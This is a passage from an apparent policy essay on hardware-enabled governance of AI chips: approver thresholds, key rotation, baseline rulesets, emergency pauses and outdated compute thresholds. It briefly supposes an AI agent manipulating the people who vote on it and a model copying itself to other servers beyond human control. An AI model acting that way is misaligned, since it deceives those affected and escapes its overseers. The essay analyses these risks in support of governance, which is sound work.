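Small states would have little reason to join a scheme in which only the major powers had keys. The paper suggests that small states could act together as a single approver. Suppose 40 of them shared one key, which they could use only when 27 agreed, and three major powers each held a key. If all four approvers had to sign, 14 small states could block any change by withholding support (40 − 27 + 1), but one acting alone could do nothing. If each of the 43 countries instead had one vote and changes needed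 a two-thirds majority of 29, the small states could pass a rule over the objections of all three major powers, which those powers would be unlikely to accept. The paper also suggests that a few large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes. This would be hard to defend, because a company could then help block restrictions on itself.

A short list of approvers with vetoes seems more likely, because the states that make and own most of the chips can refuse to take part in anything else. It protects reasonably well against new abuses but makes mistakes hard to correct.

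### Different thresholds for different changes

Approvers don't need the same level of agreement for every decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a value in a separate settings file, provided it stayed within a specified range. With seven approvers, the thresholds might be:

| Change | Approvals |
|---|---|
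| Move a location check's delay limit within a range of 4 to 6 milliseconds | 4 |
| Add, replace or remove a rule | 5 |
| Change the approvers or the thresholds | 6 |

The chip has to be able to recognise each type of change for itself. It can confirm that 5.5 lies between 4 and 6, but not that new code labelled "security patch" leaves the rules unchanged, so a lower signature threshold for patches would let four governments hide a new rule in one. Patches are often urgent, but having officials on call to sign them would be safer than accepting fewer signatures.

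The limits on small adjustments should also be fixed. If four approvers could raise a cap by 10% at a time, ten adjustments would multiply it by about 2.6, and the stricter procedure for replacing a rule would never apply.

### Changing the approvers

The list of approvers can't stay the same for ever, because governments collapse and thieves steal keys. Petrie and Aarne therefore allow an update to change who the approvers are or how many must sign. If five of seven can make that kind of change, five governments can take permanent control in two steps:

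| | Approvers | Approvals needed | Votes held by A to E and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 5 | 5 of 7 |
| After step 1 | A, B, C, D, E, H, I | 5 | 7 of 7 |
| After step 2 | A, B, C, D, E, H, I | 7 | 7 of 7 |

In step 1, A to E sign an update that replaces F and G with two friendly governments, H and I, perhaps claiming that F and G had been careless with their keys. In step 2, the new group raises the threshold to seven, supposedly to prevent hasty decisions. Every signature on both updates is valid. F and G can now return only if all seven members agree, so A can keep them out by refusing to sign, even if B, C, D and E come to regret what they did.

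Some of the five could also remove the others. Suppose the five had removed F and G without replacing them and set the new threshold at three of five. A, B and C could then remove D and E, and three governments would control a system that was supposed to require the agreement of five.

Requiring six approvers to change the list would stop both schemes at the first step, because F and G could block it together. But the same threshold would also have to protect the code that counts signatures. If five approvers can replace all the firmware on a chip, they can replace that code. Designers would have to store the list, the thresholds and the counting code where an ordinary update couldn't overwrite them.

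Requiring unanimity would be too strict here, because F could veto its own removal after a proven theft, and nobody could replace F's key if it burned in a fire. With a threshold of six, the other approvers could replace one lost key but not two.

### Letting stakeholders decide

States and companies would hold the votes in most of these schemes. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose giving the votes to the people an AI system affects. Their plan is for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and they consider managing a local electricity grid one of the most suitable uses. The people affected would decide, period by period, whether the agent received a signed licence to compute, but they wouldn't write the chip's ruleset.

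Each person has a budget of a special governance currency and can contribute some of it for or against the agent. The scheme scores each side by adding up the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total:

score = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 each. The square roots of their contributions add up to 10, and squaring that gives a score of 100. One objector gives 36 and scores 6 squared, or 36. The agent wins because it has broader support, even though the objector gave more than all the supporters together (36 against 20). Wealth still matters, since a single supporter who gave 100 would also score 100.

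To run, the agent must be within safety limits that outside experts have certified, and its supporters must have a minimum score and a large enough lead. The lead needed to start the agent is at least as large as the one needed to keep it running, so that small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off. Suppose it takes a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. The supporters' lead of 64 starts the agent. If one of them drops out, their score falls to 64 and their lead to 28, which is enough to keep the agent running but not to start it. If a second drops out, the scores are level at 36 and the agent stops.

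When the agent wins, somebody signs a licence that names the model, its computing budget and the licence period. The budget increases with the size of the lead, up to a safety ceiling that no contribution can raise. The chip then enforces the budget.

The scoring works only if each participant is a different, real person. An objector who registered under nine names and gave 4 under each would still spend 36, but would raise the score from 36 to 324, enough to defeat the five supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has verified everyone's identity. They also leave protection against collusion to other systems. That protection is just as necessary, because the objector could reach the same 324 by giving eight real friends 4 each to contribute and contributing the remaining 4 directly.

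The paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, on the grounds that a market is the wrong way to decide about it. For such harm, the certified safety ceiling has to take priority. This is sensible, but it means the proposal can't settle who should control a cap on dangerous training runs. Experts or officials would still set the ceiling, and stakeholders would choose only among the options below it. The paper also considers the scheme a poor fit for weapons and for general-purpose chatbots, which have no clearly defined community of users.

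Chandra and colleagues worry most that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. A grid agent could, for instance, keep prices low just before each vote and raise them afterwards. They suggest safeguards, such as basing compensation on verified harm rather than public opinion, but consider the problem unsolved. Their other results are mathematical proofs, and nobody has tried the scheme on real people. The main theorem assumes that participants know how much everyone else values the agent, which a city's residents would seldom know.

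The votes also don't produce a signature, so a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders' representatives would have to hold the licence key, and whoever held it could ignore the result of the vote.

### A working precedent: the internet's root key

The internet has relied on shared custody of a key since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures protect many of its answers from forgery. Resolvers, the servers that look up these answers, can check the signatures through a chain that ends at a single root key. IANA, the office that manages the root of the system, uses this key at formal ceremonies. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) shows one in El Segundo, California. Several people hold separate credentials for the equipment, so none of them can use the key alone.

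At a ceremony, several people together unlock one key, and outsiders see one signature. Under flexHEG's k-of-n approval, each approver would instead sign with its own key, so a published update would show who had approved it.

The root key is also a useful example because IANA has recently replaced it. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the schedule was:

- 11 January 2025: IANA publishes the new key, and the old key vouches for it.
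- 10 February 2025: resolvers that update automatically begin to trust the new key, after observing it for 30 days.
- 11 October 2026: the new key takes over the signing.
- 11 January 2027: IANA is due to revoke the old key.

The waiting period prevents somebody who steals the old key from immediately installing a new one. Chip approvers could replace their keys in the same way, with time for the others to object. Before the switch, ICANN, the non-profit responsible for IANA's work, reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. Afterwards it announced that the change had gone to plan, though it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry.

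The first replacement was harder. The original key was meant to last five years but stayed in use for more than eight. *DNSSEC root KSK rollover restarted*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, reports that the organisers also extended the process by a year to check that resolvers were ready. Chips would present a similar difficulty. Under IANA's timetable, a chip that sat in a warehouse from December 2024 to February 2027 would have only a revoked key. Custody arrangements also have to work in emergencies. The COVID-19 pandemic temporarily forced participants to attend the ceremonies remotely, and approvers of chip rules might have to deal with a war between their governments.

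The ceremonies are a better precedent for looking after a key than for deciding what to sign with it. Participants follow a published schedule and carry out a mostly technical task, whereas a government that signs a compute cap is making a political decision that its rivals have reason to obstruct. Another difference is that the operator of a resolver can change which root key it trusts, whereas the operator of a sealed chip could not.

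## What should rule-makers be unable to change?

A rule change can have every signature it needs and still be abusive, for example if five of seven governments vote to slow down a sixth country's chips. Many constitutions guard against similar abuses by preventing ordinary majorities from changing a few rights. No AI chip has such limits yet, but engineers could add them by storing some rules where no update can overwrite them. Any mistakes in those rules would then be permanent too.

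### A minimum that nobody can switch off

The main proposal is the baseline ruleset, which takes over when a chip's licence or current ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it would guarantee operators some computing whatever the authorities decided. It could allow any computation on a cluster (a group of connected chips) too small to do anything very dangerous. On larger clusters, it could allow particular programs that authorities had irrevocably signed as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or a specific AI model running with its safeguards in place.

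Suppose the US government stopped renewing licences for the Malaysian cloud company's chips. The hospital in Jakarta could keep reading scans if its model had been approved or could run on a small cluster, but the Indonesian university's large training run would stop. If authorities approved most popular models, companies that only run finished models might never need a licence.

Permanently approving a model is risky, because one that seems safe today might turn out years later to be useful for designing pathogens. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a state that can approve its own workloads could undermine international rules.

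A good baseline might make governments more willing to accept majority voting, because a state that lost a vote could fall back on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that this would probably not satisfy the major powers, which would still object to losing frontier AI research indefinitely.

### How high should the floor be?

Petrie and Aarne note that a generous minimum would leave little for the rules to govern, while a very small one would be almost the same as none. For scale, the 2023 US executive order made cloud companies report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, according to Ansari.

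That threshold was for reporting, but suppose a designer borrowed the first figure and let every cluster below it run freely. Petrie and Aarne put the speed of Nvidia's H100 at about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so the exemption would cover clusters of up to about 50,000 H100s. Under a cap of 10^26 operations per training run, different exemptions would have these effects:

| Largest exempt cluster | Time to reach 10^26 operations at full speed |
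|---|---|
| 8 chips | 200 years |
| 100 chips | 16 years |
| 1,000 chips | 19 months |
| 50,000 chips | 12 days |

Real training is slower than this, but an exemption for 50,000 chips would still defeat the cap, because a developer could let its licence expire and train under the baseline instead. Exempting eight chips would hardly threaten the cap, but it would help only people whose work fits on a single server. A limit between 100 and 1,000 chips would leave many hospitals and universities with useful computing power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests matching the floor to what malicious actors could obtain anyway, such as small clusters of consumer chips. This is sensible because denying honest users that much computing power would do little to stop malicious ones.

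The baseline must also limit how fast data can leave the cluster. Otherwise a developer could link fifty exempt clusters of 1,000 chips into one machine of 50,000. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. One cluster could send another a complete copy in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. At 0.1 gigabits per second, the transfer would take almost two days, which would make most kinds of joint training impractical. But Ansari lists distributed training, which spreads a run over separate sites, among the main threats to governing AI through chips. If distributed training comes to need less communication between sites, a limit that works today may fail, and nobody could tighten it on chips already sold.

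Chips could check all this with a method like the one Petrie and Aarne propose for forming clusters. The operator declares which chips will communicate, and each guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only the declared partners can read it. To get its partners' public keys, a processor either requests permission from an outside authority or consults a list stored on the chip. A baseline would need the stored list, because an authority that had to approve every cluster could also block the small ones.

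### A fallback that nobody can repair

Suppose the baseline permits clusters of 100 chips, but a bug lets an operator disguise 10,000 connected chips as 100 separate clusters. The approvers could publish a corrected version, and honest operators would probably install it. An operator trying to exploit the bug would refuse the correction and let the current ruleset expire, returning its chips to the flawed baseline. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of any permanent fallback, because nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. But if the approvers could force a repair, they could use the same power to abolish the baseline.

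Designers could reduce the risk by keeping the baseline short and proving mathematically that its code matches its specification. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept he originated, Dalrymple (2025) argues that a US military research project showed between 2013 and 2017 that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He is less sure about protecting hardware from physical attack. A proof also couldn't show that 100 chips was the right limit.

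New chips could carry a corrected baseline. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A flaw would therefore matter less over time, but operators already exploiting it could keep doing so for several years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG. The first operators would then have no guaranteed minimum, even though their chips would run the least tested firmware.

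A legal right to computing is easier to correct than a baseline built into the chip. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), if a government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computers infringes fundamental rights, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A judge can therefore allow an exception for a serious danger that the legislature didn't foresee. But the statute can't bind a foreign government that controls a chip's licence, whereas a baseline in the chip would work in any country.

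### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet lets rule-makers loosen a rule but never tighten it. This is easy to build for a single number, such as a compute cap, because the chip can reject any update that lowers it. Comparing two whole programs is much harder. A new ruleset might allow larger training runs but block some biological data, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as looser.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers the simpler method of making updates voluntary. Operators would install only those that gave them more options, so rule-makers could never impose a new burden on chips already in use. But rule-makers also couldn't respond to new evidence of danger, add a licence requirement or make operators fix a security flaw.

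The paper describes one situation in which a ratchet might be worth these drawbacks. A major AI incident convinces governments that the danger is real, but nobody knows how large it is. Frontier research pauses, and selected data centres receive new chips that run only approved work. As researchers learn more, the approvers add exceptions. Operators have some reason to keep their firmware up to date, because research chips could be designed not to share advanced models with chips whose firmware was too old to protect them. But almost all the world's existing chips would be unrestricted at first. Better training methods might also make runs below the original cap dangerous, and the ratchet would then prevent governments from lowering the cap.

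A ratchet would not prevent favouritism either. An update could double the cap for a type of chip found mainly in one country and leave the other caps unchanged. No operator would lose anything it already had, so the chips would accept the update.

### Why fairness between states is hard to write as code

Governments might worry less about being outvoted if chips refused any future rule that singled out one country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers this kind of restriction but says it is difficult to express precisely enough for a chip to apply.

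Suppose an engineer wants to protect country F from the other governments. She could make the chips reject any ruleset that names a country, but those governments could get around this by slowing down a chip model that F's companies use.

She could instead test each update's effects. Suppose F and G each have 10,000 equally fast chips, and 8,000 of F's chips but only 500 of G's are the targeted model. If an update halved that model's speed, F would lose 40% of its computing power and G would lose 2.5%. A test that rejected such unequal losses would catch the update, provided somebody supplied reliable figures on who owned which chips.

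But the test would also reject fair rules. A worldwide compute cap might affect only the two countries whose companies can afford training runs that large. If the targeted model had a dangerous security flaw, an honest decision to slow it down would harm F exactly as much as a hostile one. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to check whether the flaw existed and the slowdown was necessary.

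A court or an arbitration panel could do that, so a promise of equal treatment belongs in a treaty. Chips could enforce a cruder rule, such as a minimum speed for every chip. The other governments could still target F but could do only limited damage.

### What Dalrymple would put out of reach

Dalrymple's criteria for flexHEG use three standard ideas from computer security. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody else can alter it, and availability means nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation. Under the criteria, governments could restrict availability, even if the chip's owner resisted with secret help from a foreign state. But they could not use the chip to violate the owner's confidentiality or integrity, even after a later update.

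Physical design could enforce part of this division. Dalrymple wants flexHEG's functions to work behind a data diode, a link that lets data in but physically prevents any from leaving. The chip could still receive new rules and work out its location from signed satellite broadcasts. If a future ruleset required the chip to send out a customer's data, the diode would block the transfer. But it would also block attestations, so a government that wanted proof of compliance might have to send inspectors.

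Restrictions on availability would have to follow public policies, with no secret way to shut down an operator. Dalrymple makes an exception for confidential data used in safety tests. This is understandable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But rule-makers could abuse the exception by writing a secret test that one company's models were bound to fail, so an independent auditor should see the test.

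A published policy doesn't rule out secret orders either. Three governments could sign an order and deliver it only to chips in country F, because a chip can't check whether an order has been published. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a partial remedy for a similar problem, in which approvers secretly sign two conflicting updates. Each approver would keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs. If an approver's published orders were numbered 41, 42 and 44, outsiders would know to ask about number 43. The paper leaves the details to further research.

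Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to restrict future policies permanently, so that governments can make credible promises, such as never to block medical imaging. The chip would have to store the promise where even a unanimous update couldn't change it. As with the baseline, a badly worded promise would last as long as the chip.

### Can emergency action be both fast and reviewed?

Dalrymple suggests that policies should be updatable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need emergency shutdown powers, for example against an AI system operating outside human control. Shutting down such a system would be fairly simple if it had spread to only a few data centres that authorities could find. But flexHEG would be of little use against copies running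 on home computers, because it is meant only for specialised AI chips.

Governments could sometimes act quickly without a chip rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power supplies. This would also stop any other important computing in the building, and a government could normally order it only on its own territory. A chip rule could be narrower and work across borders.

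Because operators can block updates, a new restriction would bind all of them within ten minutes only if permission to run expired every ten minutes. The approvers would then have to sign 144 renewals a day. Officials couldn't review each one, so computers would have to sign automatically, using keys that are easier to steal than keys in a vault. Any chip that lost contact for longer than ten minutes would halt or revert to its baseline. Permissions that lasted a day would avoid most of these problems, but an operator could then ignore an emergency order for up to a day.

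Ten minutes is also too short to debate an order or test new code. Governments could do much of that work beforehand by approving a short list of emergency measures, such as pausing all training runs above 10^25 operations or blocking one identified model. Before a measure was needed, engineers could test it and critics could object to it. In an emergency, a smaller group could choose only from this list. If nobody had foreseen the danger, governments would have to use the ordinary procedure or cut the power.

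### A three-day emergency restriction

Suppose seven governments control the chips, and an ordinary change needs five signatures. An emergency procedure could work as follows:

1. Any three governments sign a measure from the approved list and publish the order with their reasons.
2. The chips save unfinished work and apply the measure for up to three days. Everything that the baseline allows continues.
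3. If five governments sign a confirmation within the three days, the measure lasts for up to 30 days. Each later extension needs six signatures.
4. Without a confirmation, the measure lapses and the chips return to their ordinary ruleset. Nobody has to sign anything.
5. The chips accept only one three-signature order in any 30 days.

Suppose A, B and C pause large training runs on a Monday morning because a model appears to have copied itself to another company's servers. The pause ends on Thursday morning unless both D and E have agreed to continue it. A thief with three stolen keys could also pause the chips, but only for three days in every 30.

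To lapse after three days, the measure must be a temporary addition to the current firmware, because rollback protection would stop the chips from returning to an older version. The chips also need a real-time clock. If they counted clock cycles instead, the count would stop whenever an operator switched a chip off, and the restriction would still be in force when the chip restarted.

The procedure has weaknesses that time limits cannot fix. Three governments could invent an emergency to interrupt a rival's military work. A hoax could use up the month's only three-signature order, so that a real emergency a week later would need five signatures. A government that stood to gain from a dangerous training run could persuade two others to withhold confirmation. Letting the measure lapse still seems the better default, because governments that remain worried could cut power to data centres on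 their own territory, while operators would have no comparable way to end a restriction that continued automatically.

### How a constitution limits emergency powers

South Africa's constitution combines speed and review in a similar way. Section 37 (reproduced in Acts Online's *States of emergency*, 1996) permits a state of emergency only under an Act of Parliament, and only when war, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. The declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The Assembly can do so only after a public debate, according to the text in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*.

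Parliament has even less time under the rules for war. Under section 203 (Acts Online, *State of national defence*, 1996), the president can declare a state of national defence but must promptly give Parliament the reasons. The declaration lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days.

| | State of emergency in South Africa | Emergency restriction on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A threat to the life of the nation | Three valid signatures |
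| First period | 21 days | 3 days |
| First extension | A majority, for up to three months | Five of seven, for up to 30 days |
| Later extensions | At least 60% | Six of seven |
| Always protected | Listed rights, including life and dignity | The baseline |
| Who can reject a false emergency | The courts | Governments that refuse to confirm |

Both arrangements require broader agreement the longer the emergency lasts. But a South African court can examine whether there was an emergency, while a chip will accept a false declaration if it has three signatures. A treaty could require evidence of a real danger and let a court punish governments that invented one, but the chips would probably have resumed work before the court ruled.

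The chips would end the restriction more reliably. A president who wanted to keep emergency powers after 21 days could ignore the deadline and hope that the police and army obeyed. On a chip, the restriction would end on time even if all three governments that imposed it wanted it to continue. Automatic enforcement leaves operators little room to object, but here it would benefit them.

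## How can a stale rule be detected?

A three-day emergency measure has little time to become outdated. A compute cap might stay on chips for years, while researchers find cheaper ways to train the same model and governments repeal the laws behind the cap. A stale rule is one that chips still enforce after its purpose, its factual basis or its legal basis has changed or gone. Nothing on the chip reveals this, because the signatures on an outdated rule remain valid. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and where to look depends on what has changed:

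| What is out of date | Example | Sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy | Developers can train a dangerous model with a tenth of the capped computation | Models below the cap now match the abilities that led the rule-maker to set it | Safety tests |
| The purpose | The activity that the rule was meant to discourage has stopped for other reasons | The harm doesn't return where the rule doesn't apply | Markets and incident records |
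| The legal basis | A new president revokes the order behind the rule | The law that the ruleset cites is no longer in force | Official registers |
| The version | A chip still runs last year's ruleset | The chip attests to an old version, or doesn't answer | Attestation reports and chip registers |

Each problem needs a different remedy. A rule-maker can often repair a drifting proxy by changing a number, but that doesn't help if the rule no longer has a purpose. A repealed law is the easiest of the four to detect, provided every rule names its legal basis, because anyone could then compare the ruleset with the official register. A lost purpose is the hardest to detect, because somebody has to work out what would happen without the rule.

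Inspectors can find old versions mostly by counting how many chips attest to each ruleset. Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips, of which 9,700 attest to the latest ruleset, 200 attest to the previous one and 100 don't answer. The 200 may belong to a slow operator. The 100 are more worrying, because *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an owner could claim chips had been lost in transit while keeping them in a secret data centre. The paper also warns that a state could delay an update until everyone else had installed it, and for a while would be the only one able to break the new rule. Inspectors therefore need to know when each chip updated as well as which version it runs.

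### How fast does a compute threshold drift?

Developers keep finding training methods that produce the same abilities with less computation. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need this many after t years:

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

At g = 3, the requirement falls to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. At g = 6, it falls to 2.8 × 10^24. Nobody knows the true rate. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year:

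| Yearly improvement | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

After two years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 400. A rule-maker therefore can't safely write a schedule of future reductions into the firmware. A schedule based on the high rate would soon ban harmless work if the true rate were low, and one based on the low rate would leave dangerous work unrestricted if the true rate were high.

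Measuring the drift is more reliable than forecasting it. Each year, an evaluator could measure the least computation a developer needs to pass a fixed test. In an early example from LawAI, the institute behind *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. This was a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year. Part of it came from cheaper computing. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, better methods and other savings would account for about 2.7-fold a year. Image classification is a narrow task, though, and the cost of developing dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would make a public measurement understate the drift.

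According to Barnett, governments must lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. He adds that developers may also become able to train such a model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, a problem that changing the threshold on monitored chips cannot fix. Alternatively, he writes, governments could slow the drift by restricting research that makes training more efficient, but they would then have to supervise researchers as well as chips.

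A lower threshold can also be harder to police. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, authorities could still monitor known facilities and track new chips at greater cost, but finding hidden facilities would become intractable. They report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

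At full speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, about 1,100 chips could produce the same capability in the same time two years later. They would use little more than 1 megawatt, so their site would be well below the size that satellites reliably detect. Sales records or whistleblowers might still reveal them, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

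Drift would also affect the baseline ruleset. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cluster of 1,000 H100s that now needs 19 months to train a model could train an equally capable one in about two months after two years. A baseline that exempted such clusters might be reasonable when engineers built it into the chip but become too generous before the chip wore out.

### Can the same threshold become too strict?

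Training budgets grow as well, so more developers cross a fixed threshold each year. If the largest training run uses 10^26 operations today and that figure grows fourfold each year, the largest run in two years will use 1.6 × 10^27. By then, many ordinary companies may be training models above a threshold of 10^26, and a regulator that wanted to examine only the most advanced models would spend most of its time on the others.

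Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, and efficiency triples each year, it should be nine times lower after two years. If it is meant to identify the largest models of the day, it should be 16 times higher. A ruleset that contains only the number 10^26 doesn't show which correction to make.

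*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours a threshold that follows the frontier. It argues that better methods also help the developers with the most computing, who are therefore likely to stay ahead and could use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. Barnett is more concerned with absolute danger, because a model that could cause a catastrophe doesn't become safe when somebody trains a larger one. Which view is right depends on whether defences arrive in time. They might for software attacks, if defenders can find and repair security holes first. That seems less likely for new pathogens, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even after a model has helped to design it. A rule-maker could reasonably use two thresholds: one for reporting, which rises with the frontier, and one for the most dangerous work, which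 falls as methods become more efficient.

### US computer exports, 1991–2006

The longest record of a drifting compute threshold comes from US controls on powerful computers. The government wanted to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Its proxy for computing power was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to LawAI, any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer in 1991. By 1994 the threshold was 1,500.

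From 1996 the government set different levels for different groups of countries. These were the levels above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

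*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted seven revisions since 1993 and found a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years. The increase averages about 2.4-fold a year.

The clearest sign that the control levels set for computers in 1995 were stale was that widely available computers had exceeded them, as a White House review found in 1999. The White House expected companies to start selling single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS within months, although four years earlier that rating had been enough to make a whole machine a "high performance computer". Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that the business computers about to exceed his 1996 limits were commodities, and that American and foreign companies expected to sell five million of them the following year.

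Officials did look for drift, and in 1999 Clinton promised further reviews every six months, but some of the changes took almost as long to come into force. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling computers above a certain level to the more sensitive countries, and Congress had 180 days to consider any increase in that level. A February 2000 decision to raise it to 12,500 MTOPS was due to take effect on 14 August. Before that date, officials had already decided on the next increase, to 28,000, according to a government announcement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. If computers improved as fast as the licence threshold rose, a level that was right when it was decided would be about a third too low 180 days later. The White House (2000) wanted Congress to shorten the wait to one month.

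Raising the number also concealed a problem with the measure. MTOPS measured the performance of one machine, but by 1999 engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, at a time when a single machine above 28,000 MTOPS needed a licence. A university in South Carolina and a research centre in India had each built clusters from such parts. A government laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

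The controls still had some value. Staff at another government laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. But government and industry experts agreed in 2000 that MTOPS was outdated, and Commerce did not convene the panel of experts GAO had recommended until 2004. In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of floating-point operations per second and adjust for the type of machine.

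A rule-maker can also raise a threshold on weak evidence that it is stale. To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the President told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. Commerce replied that it had reviewed the change thoroughly, but it did not give GAO the market analysis it said it had completed.

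The 2006 threshold was also poorly documented. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not establish why officials chose 0.75 weighted teraflops over the alternatives. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now be exported to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department considered it impractical to analyse every possible military use because technology changed so fast. That may well have been true, but in his report the President did not tell Congress this or ask it to change the requirement.

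### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The main commercial precedent for a chip-enforced rule became outdated for a different reason. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter that recognised the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. It soon added limiters to other models.

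The limiter had technical problems from the start. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally removed the limit from some cards by releasing a test version of its driver, the software that operates the card. By May 2022 the makers of mining software had announced ways around the limit on later cards too. Enforcement failed in these cases, but the rule still had a purpose.

Most of that purpose disappeared on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. Its miners no longer had a reason to buy graphics cards. Some moved to smaller currencies, but these could not support nearly as much mining. About four weeks later, in October, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter.

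Several things made this easy. Ethereum's developers had announced the date of the switch, anyone could see whether shops had graphics cards in stock, and Nvidia could withdraw its own rule without asking a legislature or a group of governments. Nvidia also had no reason to keep a limit that annoyed its customers. Even so, the limit remained on any card whose owner didn't install the new driver.

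### US rules on AI chips since 2022

New products just below a threshold are a useful warning that the threshold is badly set, because they show which features the rule measures and how much capability a company can keep while changing them. Such products appeared quickly after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. The Commerce Department responded in October 2023 with a rule that covered both new versions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the revision fairly successful, since buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling.

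Later rules had shorter lives, mostly for political reasons:

- President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- In January 2025 Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended chip controls to most of the world. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule.
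- In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 to China. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant the licences.

The reporting threshold lasted less than 15 months. At an efficiency gain of three to six times a year, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen about four- to ninefold in that time. But no official had to show that the threshold had become outdated before Trump revoked the order. A monitoring system that tracked only technology would have missed this change in the threshold's legal basis. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models uses the same 10^26 threshold, so the revocation would have removed the legal basis for a chip rule that cited only the executive order, but not for one that cited California's law.

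The diffusion rule would have been even harder for a chip to interpret. In May 2025 Commerce told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal repeal later. An official could stop enforcing it, but a program that checked rulesets against the official register would still have found the rule there. Chips that carried such a rule would need a way to receive decisions not to enforce it as well as formal repeals.

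### What an expiring ruleset can reveal

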